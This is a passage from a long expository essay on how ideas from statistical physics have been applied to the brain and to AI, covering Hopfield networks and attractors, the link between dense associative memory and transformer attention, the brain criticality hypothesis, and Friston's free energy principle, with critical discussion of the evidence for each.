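Hopfield's model did not impress many neuroscientists. Real cells come in many types, and a synapse from one cell to another need not have a counterpart in the other direction. Hopfield had already tested networks without symmetric connections. In networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights, the activity usually still came to rest, and in one such network 50 trials led to only two or three final states. Occasionally the activity alternated between two states or wandered within a small region of possible states. When he stored patterns and then deleted one of the two connections between each pair of units, the memories remained stable, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of √2, which halves the number of patterns the network can store at a given error rate.

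Later theorists worked out which results hold without symmetric connections. In 1987 Bernard Derrida, Elizabeth Gardner and Annette Zippelius solved a model with sparse connections, nearly all of them one-way. It can recall up to about 0.64 patterns per incoming connection, and recall fades gradually as the network approaches this limit. Associative memory therefore does not require symmetry, and the abrupt failure at 0.138N is not a general property of such memories. The proof that the network must settle does require symmetry. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky and colleagues showed that large networks with random asymmetric weights become chaotic if the connections are strong enough. According to Kleinfeld, symmetric connections are more common in brains than one would expect by chance.

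Hebbian weights in the model can switch between exciting and inhibiting a cell, which real synapses do not normally do. van Hemmen and Kuhn (1986) showed that a network with a suitable nonlinear learning rule can work just as well without such switches. In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, Hopfield (1984) answered the objection to binary units by replacing them with units whose output varies smoothly.

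The two states of a spin were originally meant to represent the all-or-none spikes of nerve cells, but Bialek notes that most researchers now take the variables to be something coarser, such as a time-averaged firing rate. Reinterpreting a borrowed equation is fine, but if researchers can do it after seeing the data, a mismatch with the brain never counts against the model. Researchers who fit Ising models to recorded neurons avoid this problem by deciding beforehand that a spin represents whether a cell fired within a short time bin.

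These replies show that a brain could store memories this way despite its untidy wiring. To find out whether brains do, researchers had to look for attractors, the stable states towards which a network's activity moves.

### Attractors in brains

The best evidence concerns quantities that vary continuously, such as the direction an animal is facing. For direction, the stable states have to form an unbroken ring. A network can achieve this if each cell excites its neighbours on the ring and inhibits cells further away. A single bump of activity then forms and can rest at any position. Sompolinsky and colleagues described such a model in 1995 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to the orientation of edges.

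Twenty years later, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a bump of this kind in the fly. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, and moved a visual scene around it to match its turns. One bump of activity moved around a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain as it turned. The bump persisted in darkness and kept following the fly's turns, though errors built up. In 2017 Jayaraman's group used light to activate cells elsewhere on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared, as the model predicts for a ring that can hold only one.

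Grid cells in rats provide a two-dimensional case. Each cell fires at many places on the floor, arranged in a triangular grid, and cells whose grids have the same spacing form a module. Because the grid repeats in two directions, walking far enough in either direction returns the module to the same pattern of activity. The possible patterns should therefore form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. In 2022 Richard Gardner and colleagues recorded from many hundreds of grid cells at once. They treated a module's activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and used a method that counts the holes in the resulting cloud of points. They found a single piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, which matches a torus.

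While rats are running, a torus is weak evidence for an attractor, because any cells that fire in a grid pattern will trace one out, whatever makes them fire. But the torus was also present while the rats slept, which is hard to explain if sensory signals impose the pattern. We would expect it if the connections between the cells maintain the pattern.

Experiments have also found separate stable states like those in Hopfield's model. In 2019 Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues trained mice to remember briefly which way to lick, and disturbed activity in the frontal cortex for part of that time. The activity usually returned to one of two patterns, and when it ended up in the wrong one, the mouse tended to lick the wrong way. Two stable states are far fewer than a store of thousands of memories would need. Kleinfeld mentions the criticism that attractor models have succeeded only for behaviours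 with few degrees of freedom.

These experiments support attractors more than they support energy functions. The cells that shift the fly's bump connect to the ring with an offset to one side or the other. These connections are not symmetric, and a bump that keeps circling as the fly turns cannot always be moving downhill in energy.

### The physicists and their prize

Most of the theory of Hopfield's network came from statistical physicists, who had recently explained how materials behave near continuous phase transitions. Toulouse, one of them, recalls that this success "nurtured a conquering mood", and he dates the heyday of their work on the network to about 1984–1988. Eytan Domany, another participant, told the American Institute of Physics magazine *Physics Today* (AIP, 2024) that physicists are "versatile, curious, and arrogant—in a positive way".

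The physicists working on associative memory published largely in physics journals, such as *Physical Review Letters* and *Europhysics Letters*, and wrote mainly for each other. An article in *Europhysics News* (1990) presents recall as a system of neurons moving "downhill in the energy landscape". Toulouse was aware of the danger of "scientific tourism", in which visitors to a field fail to see its deeper problems. He also says that many biologists spontaneously rejected any model that showed the influence of physics. He had seen a similar quarrel over polymers, in which physicists studied what all very long chain molecules have in common and many chemists replied that the interesting part was how they differ.

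The work also benefited physics. Neural networks proved ideal test cases for the theory of spin glasses, and theorists later compared the loss surfaces of deep networks to spin glasses. Hopfield's equations spread within biology too. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, review their use in work on how cells become different types and how molecules assemble themselves. Neuroscience also gained a practical tool, a microscope that can see deep into living tissue. In 1981 Hopfield persuaded Arno Penzias of Bell Laboratories to invest in neuroscience, including experiments. Winfried Denk, who had helped to invent the microscope, came to Bell in 1993 and developed its use in the brain. This kind of microscope later revealed the fly's ring.

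In 2024 Hopfield and Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Some physicists complained publicly that this work was not physics. Ellen Moons, the chair of the Nobel committee, pointed out that physicists use neural networks in many areas, for example to develop new materials (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). That is a weak defence, because physicists also use statistics, and this does not make statistics a part of physics. The philosopher Peter Ludlow (2025) has no objection to computer scientists winning the prize. He argues in *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* that computational models describe properties that must ultimately be grounded in the physical world, but this would make almost any science eligible.

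Bialek makes the better argument that the kinds of questions physicists ask, and the kinds of answers they look for, define physics, whatever the subject. By that standard, calculating the storage limit is clearly physics. The case is harder to make for the networks behind today's AI, which developers train by backpropagation, a method that involves no equilibrium. Bialek himself says that large language models are very far from Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine.

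### Dense memories and attention

There is, however, a more recent connection. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield changed the energy function to allow far more memories. Let a·s be the sum of aᵢsᵢ over all units, which equals N when the state matches pattern a exactly. Apart from constants, the original energy is minus the sum of the squares of a·s, b·s and so on. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a steeper function F:

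E = −[F(a·s) + F(b·s) + F(c·s) + …]

In a network of 100 units, a perfect match has an overlap of 100, while an unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 10 in magnitude. Squaring the overlaps makes the match count 100 times as much as an unrelated pattern. Raising them to the fourth power makes it count 10,000 times as much, so the network can store many more patterns before their combined effect obscures the match. With nth powers, the number of patterns a network of N units can store grows as Nⁿ⁻¹, and with an exponential function it grows exponentially with N.

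One way to build a network with this capacity from ordinary connections between pairs of units is to add a hidden unit for every stored pattern. Storing K patterns across N visible units then takes N × K connections, one for each bit stored. The network holds more because it is bigger, and its capacity is exponential only relative to the number of visible units.

In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues adapted the exponential version to units with continuous values. Its update rule is

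new s = p₁a + p₂b + p₃c + …

where p₁ is proportional to exp(β a·s), p₂ to exp(β b·s) and so on, and they add up to one. If the overlaps with two stored patterns are 2 and 0, then at β = 1 the new state is a mixture of 88% of the first and 12% of the second. At β = 5 it is almost exactly the first.

A transformer's attention mechanism uses the same formula. It compares a list of numbers for the current token (the query) with a list for each available token (the key), and uses the results to form a weighted average. The query corresponds to s and the keys to the stored patterns. Demming (2024) suggests in *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards* that such connections may help explain how "black box" algorithms reach their conclusions.

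The attention formula matches the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, which explains why attention can pick out one item from a long text. But the "memories" are the tokens of the current text, not what the model learned in training. Transformers also average a separate set of vectors, the values, which generally differ from the keys, so the result need not be a cleaned-up version of any key. And each layer takes a single step, then the next layer uses different weights, whereas the proof that the energy falls applies to repeating the same step with the same patterns. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to think that a language model settles into an energy minimum as it produces an answer. Krotov and colleagues have designed an "energy transformer" that does have an energy function, but they had to change the architecture to get one.

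Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) describes a more testable application, to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to Krotov and his colleagues, such a model works like a dense memory. With few training images it reproduces them, but as their number grows, the landscape becomes so rugged that the model is more likely to settle on an image that was never stored. These new images correspond to the states that counted as errors in Hopfield's network. Most theories of learning would also predict less copying with more data, but this account makes a more distinctive prediction, that at an intermediate stage the model returns repeatedly to particular images that were not in its training set. Bao Pham, Krotov and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had found such images in trained diffusion models.

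## Criticality in the brain

A Hopfield network can recall its memories only below a phase transition, which it crosses when it stores too many. Other theorists have argued that a system handles information best at or very near a phase transition. The criticality hypothesis applies this idea to the brain. It proposes that the brain operates near a continuous phase transition, for example between activity that dies away and activity that spreads without limit.

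### The edge of chaos

An early version of this idea concerned cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once according to a fixed table, which gives a cell's next value for every combination of its own value and its neighbours' values. Christopher Langton described each table by a number λ, the fraction of its entries that are 1. As he raised λ from 0 towards ½, the typical automaton first froze, then fell into short cycles and finally looked random. Just before the random regime, patterns were complicated and lasted a long time. Langton compared the boundary between the ordered and random regimes, known as the edge of chaos, to the transition between a solid and a fluid. Computation requires a system to store and transmit information, and he expected to find both abilities together only near this boundary.

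Norman Packard tested the idea by evolving automata to turn a whole row to 1s if it began with more 1s than 0s, and to 0s if it began with more 0s. A program kept the rule tables that did best, recombined them and added random changes. After 100 generations, most tables had λ near 0.24 or 0.83, close to the values of about 0.25 and 0.80 where Packard had located the edge of chaos.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times. Their evolved tables clustered near λ = 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up in the critical regions. They had to guess some of Packard's settings, but they also gave an argument that does not depend on them. The task treats 0s and 1s alike. A table with more 0s than 1s will remove 1s from some rows in which 1s are the majority, and may turn the majority into a minority. A good table for this task should therefore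 have λ near ½, wherever the edge of chaos is. A table that other researchers had designed by hand outperformed all the evolved ones, and its λ is exactly ½.

Computation and phase transitions may still be linked. λ predicts only the average behaviour of many tables, and the hand-designed table is not chaotic even though most tables with the same λ are. But the task determined which values of λ could succeed, so Packard's experiment could not support a general claim about computation.

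### Branching and avalanches

In the brain, the idea of criticality starts from how activity spreads. Suppose each active cell activates σ others, on average, in the next time step. One active cell then leads to an average of σⁿ active cells after n steps. After 20 steps, that is 0.12 cells with σ = 0.9 and 6.7 with σ = 1.1. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and σ is its branching ratio. Below σ = 1, a burst of activity involves 1/(1 − σ) activations on average, which is 10 at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. At σ = 1 the average is infinite, although every burst still dies out eventually.

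At σ = 1, one can work out how often bursts of each size occur. Suppose each active cell activates two others or none, with equal probability. Go through the active cells one at a time and keep count of those still waiting. The count starts at 1. Each cell leaves the queue and adds two new cells or none, so the count goes up or down by one, as if on the toss of a coin. The burst is over when the count reaches zero, and its size s is the number of tosses. The chance that such a game lasts longer than s tosses falls as 1/√s. The chance that it ends at about toss s is the rate at which this curve declines:

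P(s) ∝ s^(−3/2)

This is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. A burst ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, whether the sizes compared are 1 and 10 or 1,000 and 10,000, so bursts have no typical size. Their durations also follow a power law, with an exponent of −2. Physicists call bursts of this kind avalanches.

A network at σ = 1 might have practical advantages. Below that value, a signal fades before crossing the network. Above it, almost any input soon activates most of the cells, so different inputs produce nearly the same output. In a 2006 model, Osame Kinouchi and Mauro Copelli found that a critical network also has a larger dynamic range, meaning it can distinguish a wider range of stimulus strengths. Below the critical point, the model's response to weak stimuli is proportional to their strength. At the critical point, the response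 grows only as the square root, so a hundredfold range of responses covers a ten-thousandfold range of stimuli. *Critical role for resource constraints in neural models* adds increased storage capacity to these possible advantages.

In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz looked for avalanches in living tissue. They grew slices of rat cortex for about four weeks on grids of 60 electrodes, 0.2 millimetres apart, and recorded seven of these cultures for 70 hours in total. The electrodes measured the local field potential, which is the voltage in the fluid around many cells. A sharp dip in this voltage suggests that a group of nearby cells has fired together. They counted every large dip as an event and divided time into bins of about 4 milliseconds. They defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of bins containing events, with an empty bin before and after it.

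The number of electrodes in an avalanche followed a power law with an exponent of −1.50, and the distribution of durations began with a slope close to −2. One active electrode led to an average of 1.04 active electrodes in the next bin (σ = 1.04). When Beggs and Plenz analysed only 15 or 30 electrodes, the power law ended at about 15 or 30, so the grid and not the tissue seemed to limit the size of avalanches. A drug that blocks inhibition destroyed the power law and left mostly very small and very large avalanches. They also simulated small layered networks, which transmitted the most information when σ was close to 1.

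The agreement with theory is less precise than an exponent of −1.50 suggests, because the exponent depends on the width of the bins. Wide bins merge separate avalanches, and narrow ones split single avalanches. Beggs and Plenz chose their bin width to match the average interval between events. But *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* reports that in recordings from electrodes deep in human brains, the exponent went from about −3.1 to about −1.3 as the bins became more than 100 times wider, so some bin width will give −1.5.

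### Power laws without criticality

The threshold for counting a dip as an event matters too. Touboul and Destexhe (2010), in *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?*, analysed recordings from the cortex of awake cats. The distribution of avalanche sizes looked like a power law when the threshold was high, but exponential when it was low. An exponential distribution would mean that avalanches do have a typical size. Upward peaks in the voltage, which were unrelated to cell firing, gave similar graphs, as did dips with randomly shuffled times. A stricter statistical test favoured the exponential when they measured size by adding up the heights of the dips, but was inconclusive when they only counted the dips. Avalanches from a simulated critical network easily passed as a power law, so the method could recognize one.

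Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, disagreed. In recordings from the upper layers of the cortex, the power law still fit under stricter statistical tests and disappeared when the data were shuffled. But these avalanches were again made up of dips in the field potential. *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings* used spikes from up to 160 individual cells in cats, monkeys and people, and avalanche sizes never clearly followed a power law.

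Spikes are closer to what the hypothesis is about, but even a large array records only a tiny fraction of the cells in the tissue. When an avalanche passes through unrecorded cells, the data show a silence, and the analysis counts one large avalanche as two small ones. A critical network can therefore appear noncritical. Field potentials tend to produce the opposite error, because neighbouring electrodes pick up some of the same signal, so their recordings appear correlated even when the activity of nearby cells is not.

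*Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* simulates networks that have the same kind of phase transition as a branching process. Recording only some of the cells and adjusting the bins, as experimenters do, gave exponents like those measured in rats, which differ from −3/2 and −2. Mismatched exponents therefore don't rule out the hypothesis, but this flexibility also makes matching exponents weaker support for it.

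A more serious objection is that networks far from any phase transition can produce the right exponents. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015) simulated a standard network of excitatory and inhibitory cells. Over a wide range of settings, activity in this network spreads until it triggers enough inhibition to silence it. The avalanches had exponents of −1.42 for size and −2.11 for duration. They then simulated 2,000 unconnected cells that fired at random and independently, apart from a shared firing rate that drifted up and down. The exponents were similar, at −1.47 for size and −1.9 for duration.

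The reason is that a mixture of exponentials can look like a power law. At any fixed firing rate, long avalanches are exponentially rare. Let x be the probability that a time bin contains no spikes. An avalanche of T bins needs T bins in a row with spikes in them, which happens with probability (1 − x)ᵀ. As the shared rate drifts, x changes, and the long avalanches come from the times when x is small. For a large number of cells and a slow drift, the average over all values of x is proportional to

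∫ x(1 − x)ᵀ dx = 1/((T + 1)(T + 2)), with x from 0 to 1

For long avalanches this is close to 1/T², which has the same exponent as a critical branching process, even though the cells in this model do not influence one another.

### Stricter tests

Researchers who accepted that a power law alone proves little began to look at how the exponents fit together. Suppose P(s) falls as s^(−a), P(T) falls as T^(−b), and the average size of avalanches of duration T grows as T^γ. Then theory predicts

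γ = (b − 1)/(a − 1)

For a critical branching process, this gives 1/0.5 = 2. Another test, called shape collapse, compares how avalanches rise and fall. If one stretches short and long avalanches to the same length and adjusts their heights, their average profiles should lie on a single curve.

Touboul and Destexhe's models passed the second test, since profiles collapsed even for the unconnected cells. They failed the first: in the connected network, the exponents for size and duration implied a γ of 2.64, but the measured value was 1.50. The exponent relation therefore seemed to separate real criticality from imitations, and the neuroscientist Keith Hengen called it "the only true signature of criticality" in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019). His group had recorded individual cells in the visual cortex of rats for long periods. When the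 researchers closed one of a rat's eyes, the signs of criticality disappeared, then returned over about a day.

Data from awake mice the same year were less favourable. Copelli and his colleague Pedro Carelli, who had also used the exponent relation, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that the data challenged the idea that the brain tends to stay near the critical point. They had not run the experiment themselves, and Copelli thought that poor sleep might have affected the mice.

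The exponent relation is also easier to satisfy than Hengen's remark implies. If avalanches of duration T all have sizes close to T^γ, then an avalanche lasts longer than T exactly when it is larger than T^γ. The probability of lasting longer than T falls as T^(1−b), and the probability of being larger than T^γ falls as T^(γ(1−a)). Setting the two exponents equal gives the relation, which therefore follows from power laws and a tight link between size and duration, without a phase transition. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, point out that several non-critical systems satisfy it.

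In 2021 Destexhe and Touboul found the relation even in the two models that had failed the test before. Recordings contain few very long avalanches, so experimenters fit their power laws only up to a cutoff. When Destexhe and Touboul did the same with their simulated data, both models satisfied the relation for a range of cutoffs.

Beggs replied in 2022 that in living networks, unlike in models like these, the signs of criticality arise from interactions between cells, involve correlations over long times, and support information processing. This is a good answer to the model with unconnected cells but a weaker one to the connected network, where interactions between cells do produce the bursts and silences.

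### Ising models fitted to recorded cells

A separate line of evidence does not use avalanches. In 2006 Elad Schneidman and colleagues recorded cells in the retina of salamanders and noted, for each bin of 20 milliseconds, which cells had fired. They wanted a model that reproduced how often each cell fired and how often each pair fired together, but assumed nothing else. That is the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among all those that match the measurements, and it has the form of an Ising model:

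P(s) = exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + ½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)/Z

Here sᵢ records whether cell i fired, hᵢ sets how readily it fires, and Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly cells i and j tend to fire together. For groups of ten cells, the model accounted for about 90% of the correlation in the data, though it included interactions only between pairs. The equation is borrowed from physics, and a positive J does not mean that two cells are connected by a synapse, because cells that respond to the same spot of light also tend to fire together.

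Gašper Tkačik and colleagues used extended models of this kind to look for a critical point in 2015, in recordings of up to 160 retinal cells during natural films. They defined the energy of a firing pattern as E = −ln P and introduced an artificial temperature T, with each pattern's probability proportional to exp(−E/T). At T = 1 the model describes the real retina, and its other temperatures correspond to nothing in the experiment. From the model they calculated the specific heat per cell:

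C/N = (variance of E)/(NT²)

In a magnet, energy fluctuations become very large at the critical temperature, so the specific heat peaks there, and the peak grows with the size of the magnet. Tkačik and colleagues found a similar peak for cells in the retina. It grew higher and moved closer to T = 1 as they included more cells, and they concluded that the retina's activity is near a critical point.

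A signal shared by all the cells can produce the same growth. Suppose each cell fires in 10% of bins, independently of the others. The energy is then a sum of N independent terms, so its variance is proportional to N, and the specific heat per cell at T = 1 is 0.43 for any number of cells. Now suppose that a change in the film switches all the cells together between a 5% and a 15% chance of firing, with each state equally common. The cells still fire in 10% of bins on average and still do not affect one another, but their contributions to the energy rise and fall together, which adds a term proportional to N² to the variance. The specific heat per cell is about 1.7 for 100 cells and 13 for 1,000, and it keeps growing as more cells are added.

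When firing patterns are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of each is often roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. This is Zipf's law, which is another sign of a critical point in these models. In 2014, David Schwab, Ilya Nemenman and Pankaj Mehta proved that a large group of cells will obey it without fine-tuning if the cells respond to a hidden signal that varies enough. Laurence Aitchison and colleagues extended the explanation in 2016 to other kinds of data, including word frequencies.

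In 2017, Marcel Nonnenmacher and colleagues identified a problem with how researchers study the effect of group size. Researchers can't enlarge a retina, so they choose larger random groups of cells from the same recording. The average correlation between two cells is then the same in a group of 20 as in a group of 100. In a growing piece of iron away from its critical temperature, the average correlation falls, because most of the added atoms are far from any given atom and almost uncorrelated with it. Nonnenmacher and colleagues showed that the specific heat per cell must keep growing whenever the average correlation doesn't fall with group size. Their simulated retina reproduced the peak in specific heat, although its signals only flowed forward and nothing was tuned.

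Even if the distribution of patterns is critical in the mathematical sense, whatever produced it, the peak gives no reason to think that evolution or learning has tuned the retina. Cells responding to almost any film would show the same peak.

### A set point or a broad phase

In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Hengen and Woodrow Shew defend a stronger version of the hypothesis. They compare 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024 and argue that criticality is a set point, a state that a healthy brain keeps returning to, as the body does to its normal temperature. Both discussed the argument with The Transmitter (2025). In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain". He and Shew attribute a long-standing controversy in the field to a simple choice of method unrelated to the brain's activity.

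Choices of method can have such effects, as the bins in the human recordings show. Settling these choices would explain why experimenters disagree with each other, but it would not answer Touboul and Destexhe's objection. If a test accepts networks that are not critical, applying it to 143 datasets does not make it more selective. The set-point idea is an improvement in one respect, because it predicts what should happen after a disturbance. The best evidence for it so far comes from the rats with a closed eye.

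The claim that criticality is optimal also needs more support. Touboul and Destexhe measured the entropy of firing patterns in their simulated network, which researchers have used to measure how much information a network can represent. The entropy was as high when the cells fired steadily, without avalanches, as when avalanches followed power laws. Sipling and colleagues add that most studies of criticality's benefits show only that the benefits occur together with long-range correlations, which do not require a critical point. They also mention the possibility that a brain needs only to be good enough at each task, and that beyond that point saving energy matters more.

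Simões, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, applied the hypothesis to the fact that cells in larger brains fire less often. They derived mathematically that if critical avalanches govern activity, total activity must grow more slowly than the size of the system, and their predicted exponents agree with measurements across mammals. This is welcome evidence from outside avalanche statistics. But many biological quantities grow more slowly than body or organ size, for a variety of reasons, so the agreement does not single out criticality as the explanation.

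Sipling and colleagues propose instead that the power laws come from the supplies cells need to fire, such as ATP and the packets of chemicals released at synapses. Firing draws on these supplies, but they fall and recover much more slowly than activity changes. A region's supplies therefore reflect its recent activity and influence what it does next. In simulations of this process, distant regions became correlated and avalanches followed power laws when the supplies ran down over about 25 to 82 of the model's time units. When the supplies ran down faster, there was little activity, and when they ran down more slowly, activity never stopped.

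If this model is right, power laws appear throughout a whole phase, and the brain does not have to tune itself to a critical point. The model could also account for the return of signs of criticality in the rats after about a day, since the slow supplies would need time to settle again after a disturbance. So far the result comes only from simulations, and Sipling and colleagues accept that self-organized criticality, in which a system drives itself to its critical point, fits existing data about equally well.

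Better measures of criticality may help. *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality* (2026) proposes one based on Fisher information, which measures how much a probability distribution changes when a parameter changes slightly. Near a phase transition, a small change in the parameter has a large effect. But if the parameter is the temperature of a fitted Ising model, the Fisher information at T = 1 is the variance of the energy, which shared input also inflates. Any such measure therefore needs to be tested on cells that share an input but do not interact.

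An experiment could distinguish the two accounts more directly. Sipling and colleagues suggest adding increasing doses of 2-deoxyglucose, which slows ATP production, to cultures like those of Beggs and Plenz, while recording both the avalanches and how quickly the synapses recover their supplies. If the cultures sit at a critical point, the power law should soon become an exponential as recovery slows. If they are in a broad phase, the power law should persist despite a large change in the recovery time.

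## The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced the free energy principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings. He argues that all such things behave as if they were minimizing their free energy. This free energy is a quantity from statistics, not the free energy of physics. Hinton and others had already given the physicists' formula a new meaning in statistics.

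### From joules to probabilities

Helmholtz's free energy, F = U − TS, measures how much work a system can do at a constant temperature. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, give the example of molecules in a box. If the molecules all move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if they move randomly with the same energy, only part of it can become work. Helmholtz also held that perception is unconscious inference, in which we work out what probably caused the signals from our senses, but he never connected this idea to free energy.

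Hinton and his colleagues did so in the 1990s, to solve a practical problem. Suppose x is an observation and z one of its possible causes. The correct probability of each cause after seeing x, called the posterior, is p(x,z)/p(x). But p(x) is a sum over all possible combinations of causes, and 30 yes-or-no causes already have a billion combinations. One can instead start with a guess q(z), a probability for each cause, and improve it by lowering the variational free energy:

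F = E_q[ln q(z) − ln p(x,z)]

E_q means the average over q. This is Helmholtz's formula with the energy of each cause defined as −ln p(x,z) and the temperature set to 1. The Boltzmann distribution for these energies is p(x,z) divided by its sum over all causes, which is the posterior. Its free energy is −ln p(x), a quantity Friston calls surprise. Any other guess has a higher free energy:

F = −ln p(x) + D(q‖posterior)

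D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The first formula does not contain p(x), so one can bring q closer to the posterior without calculating the sum.

Suppose a noise has two possible causes, equally likely beforehand. One produces the noise 80% of the time and the other 20%. Then p(x,z) is 0.4 for the first cause and 0.1 for the second, p(x) is their sum, 0.5, and the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats.

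| Guess q | Average energy | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 80% and 20% (the posterior) | 1.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The undecided guess has a free energy 0.22 nats above the minimum (calculated before rounding), and this gap is its divergence from the posterior. A guess that is certain of the more likely cause has exactly the same free energy in this example.

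In *A View of the EM Algorithm*, Neal and Hinton used this function to improve a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables, which alternates between estimating those variables and adjusting the model. They showed that both steps raise the same function, which "resembles negative free energy", so a program can adjust the model after processing only part of the data. The Helmholtz machine, which Hinton and Neal designed with Peter Dayan and Richard Zemel, is a network with two sets of connections. One set estimates the causes of an input, and the other simulates inputs from causes. A single pass through the network produces the estimate, so the network does not have to settle first, as a Boltzmann machine does.

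So far, this is a successful use of borrowed equations. F is measured in nats, a unit of information, and an animal that improves its guess doesn't necessarily use less energy. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) writes that Friston often conflated the two free energies, especially in early work. Kenny also works out that they would coincide only if the probabilities in the brain's model were those of the brain's own physical states at thermal equilibrium. Kenny calls this line of thought speculative, and there is no obvious reason why a model of the outside world should have those probabilities.

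Other writers have closely linked physical free energy with Friston's. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, the two vary in much the same way in the brain, because a new situation is surprising and also brings more blood and therefore more ATP. But the free energy in ATP is a resource that the brain uses, whereas Friston's is a measure of how badly a model fits. *An economic model of the drives from Friston's free energy perspective* proposes that his quantity is the energy Freud was looking for, one that "demands" work from the mind. But Freud's Q was supposed to flow between nerve cells and build up behind barriers, and Friston's quantity cannot do either because it is a divergence between two probability distributions.

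### Perception and action

Friston's work combines a method of inference, a model of the cortex and a principle about nearly everything, and they need separate evidence. The method is standard statistics. The model of the cortex is predictive coding, in which higher areas send predictions to lower ones and receive the errors in return. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published such a model of the visual cortex in 1999, and one can derive similar equations by minimizing F. Suppose the brain expects an object to be at distance m and receives a noisy signal x. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, with variances Vₘ and Vₓ, the free energy of a best guess μ is, apart from constants,

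F = (x − μ)²/2Vₓ + (μ − m)²/2Vₘ

To move downhill, μ has to change at a rate proportional to

(x − μ)/Vₓ − (μ − m)/Vₘ

Both terms are prediction errors, and the more reliable source gets more weight. If the brain expects 10 metres, the signal indicates 14 and the variances are equal, the guess settles at 12. If the signal's variance is a third of the expectation's, the guess settles at 13.

Predictive coding could be shown to be wrong, because it requires cells that signal errors and respond less to predictable input. In Rao and Ballard's simulation, such cells responded strongly to a short bar and less to a long one, as many cells in the visual cortex do. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post, attacks the principle but accepts that a hypothesis about what the cortex does is substantive because "it might be true or it might be false".

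Perception can reduce F only as far as the surprise, −ln p(x). To reduce it further, an animal has to change x by acting, which Friston calls active inference. The brain predicts the sensations it would have if the body were in its usual state, and reflexes make the predictions come true. For example, an animal that expects a body temperature of 37 °C finds 35 °C surprising, so it shivers to warm itself.

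Critics asked why animals that minimize surprise don't shut themselves in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and colleagues replied in 2012 that an animal that expects to eat and explore would find a dark room very surprising. That is a fair answer, but it means the predictions come from the expectations researchers attribute to the animal. Researchers can turn any cost function C(x) into expectations by making p(x) proportional to exp(−C(x)), and an animal that minimizes the cost will then also minimize surprise. Without independent evidence of what the animal expects, no behaviour could count against the claim that it minimizes surprise.

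Engineers can build agents with active inference without accepting the principle. These agents usually plan by minimizing an "expected free energy" of their future observations, but Kenny shows that they can plan without it by using standard methods, which minimize a single divergence. A robot that works well is therefore not evidence that living things obey the principle.

### The argument from boundaries

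For the principle itself, Friston argues from the physics of noisy systems. The argument has changed over the years, but Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, set out a recent version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A system changes according to fixed rules plus random noise. In the long run it spends a stable share of its time in each state, which gives every state a probability p.
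2. Its variables fall into four groups: external, sensory, active and internal. The external and internal variables affect each other only through the sensory and active ones, as the inside of a cell and its surroundings do through the membrane.
3. The sensory and active variables form a Markov blanket. Once one knows their current state, the internal state provides no further information about the external state.
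4. The system's average motion consists of a drift towards more probable states and a circulation that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The circulation does not link the four groups.
5. For each state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. One can therefore treat the internal state as standing for a guess q about what is outside.
6. The most likely internal state then moves in the direction that lowers the free energy of this guess, so the system looks as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. Its active states seem to make those sensations less surprising.

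The drift in step 4 occurs even in simple physical systems. A marble in a shaken bowl is most often near the bottom, and on average it moves towards the bottom. Saying that the marble "minimizes surprise" means only that it tends to return to where it usually is. The claim about inference depends on the blanket and its consequences.

### Objections to the derivation

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines Friston's 2013 version and some later ones, and proves by counterexample that step 3 does not follow from step 2. It does not follow because a blanket blocks influences only in the present. Suppose a sensory variable fluctuates and affects both sides. A moment later the variable has changed again, but both sides still carry traces of the fluctuation, so they remain correlated even given the blanket's current state.

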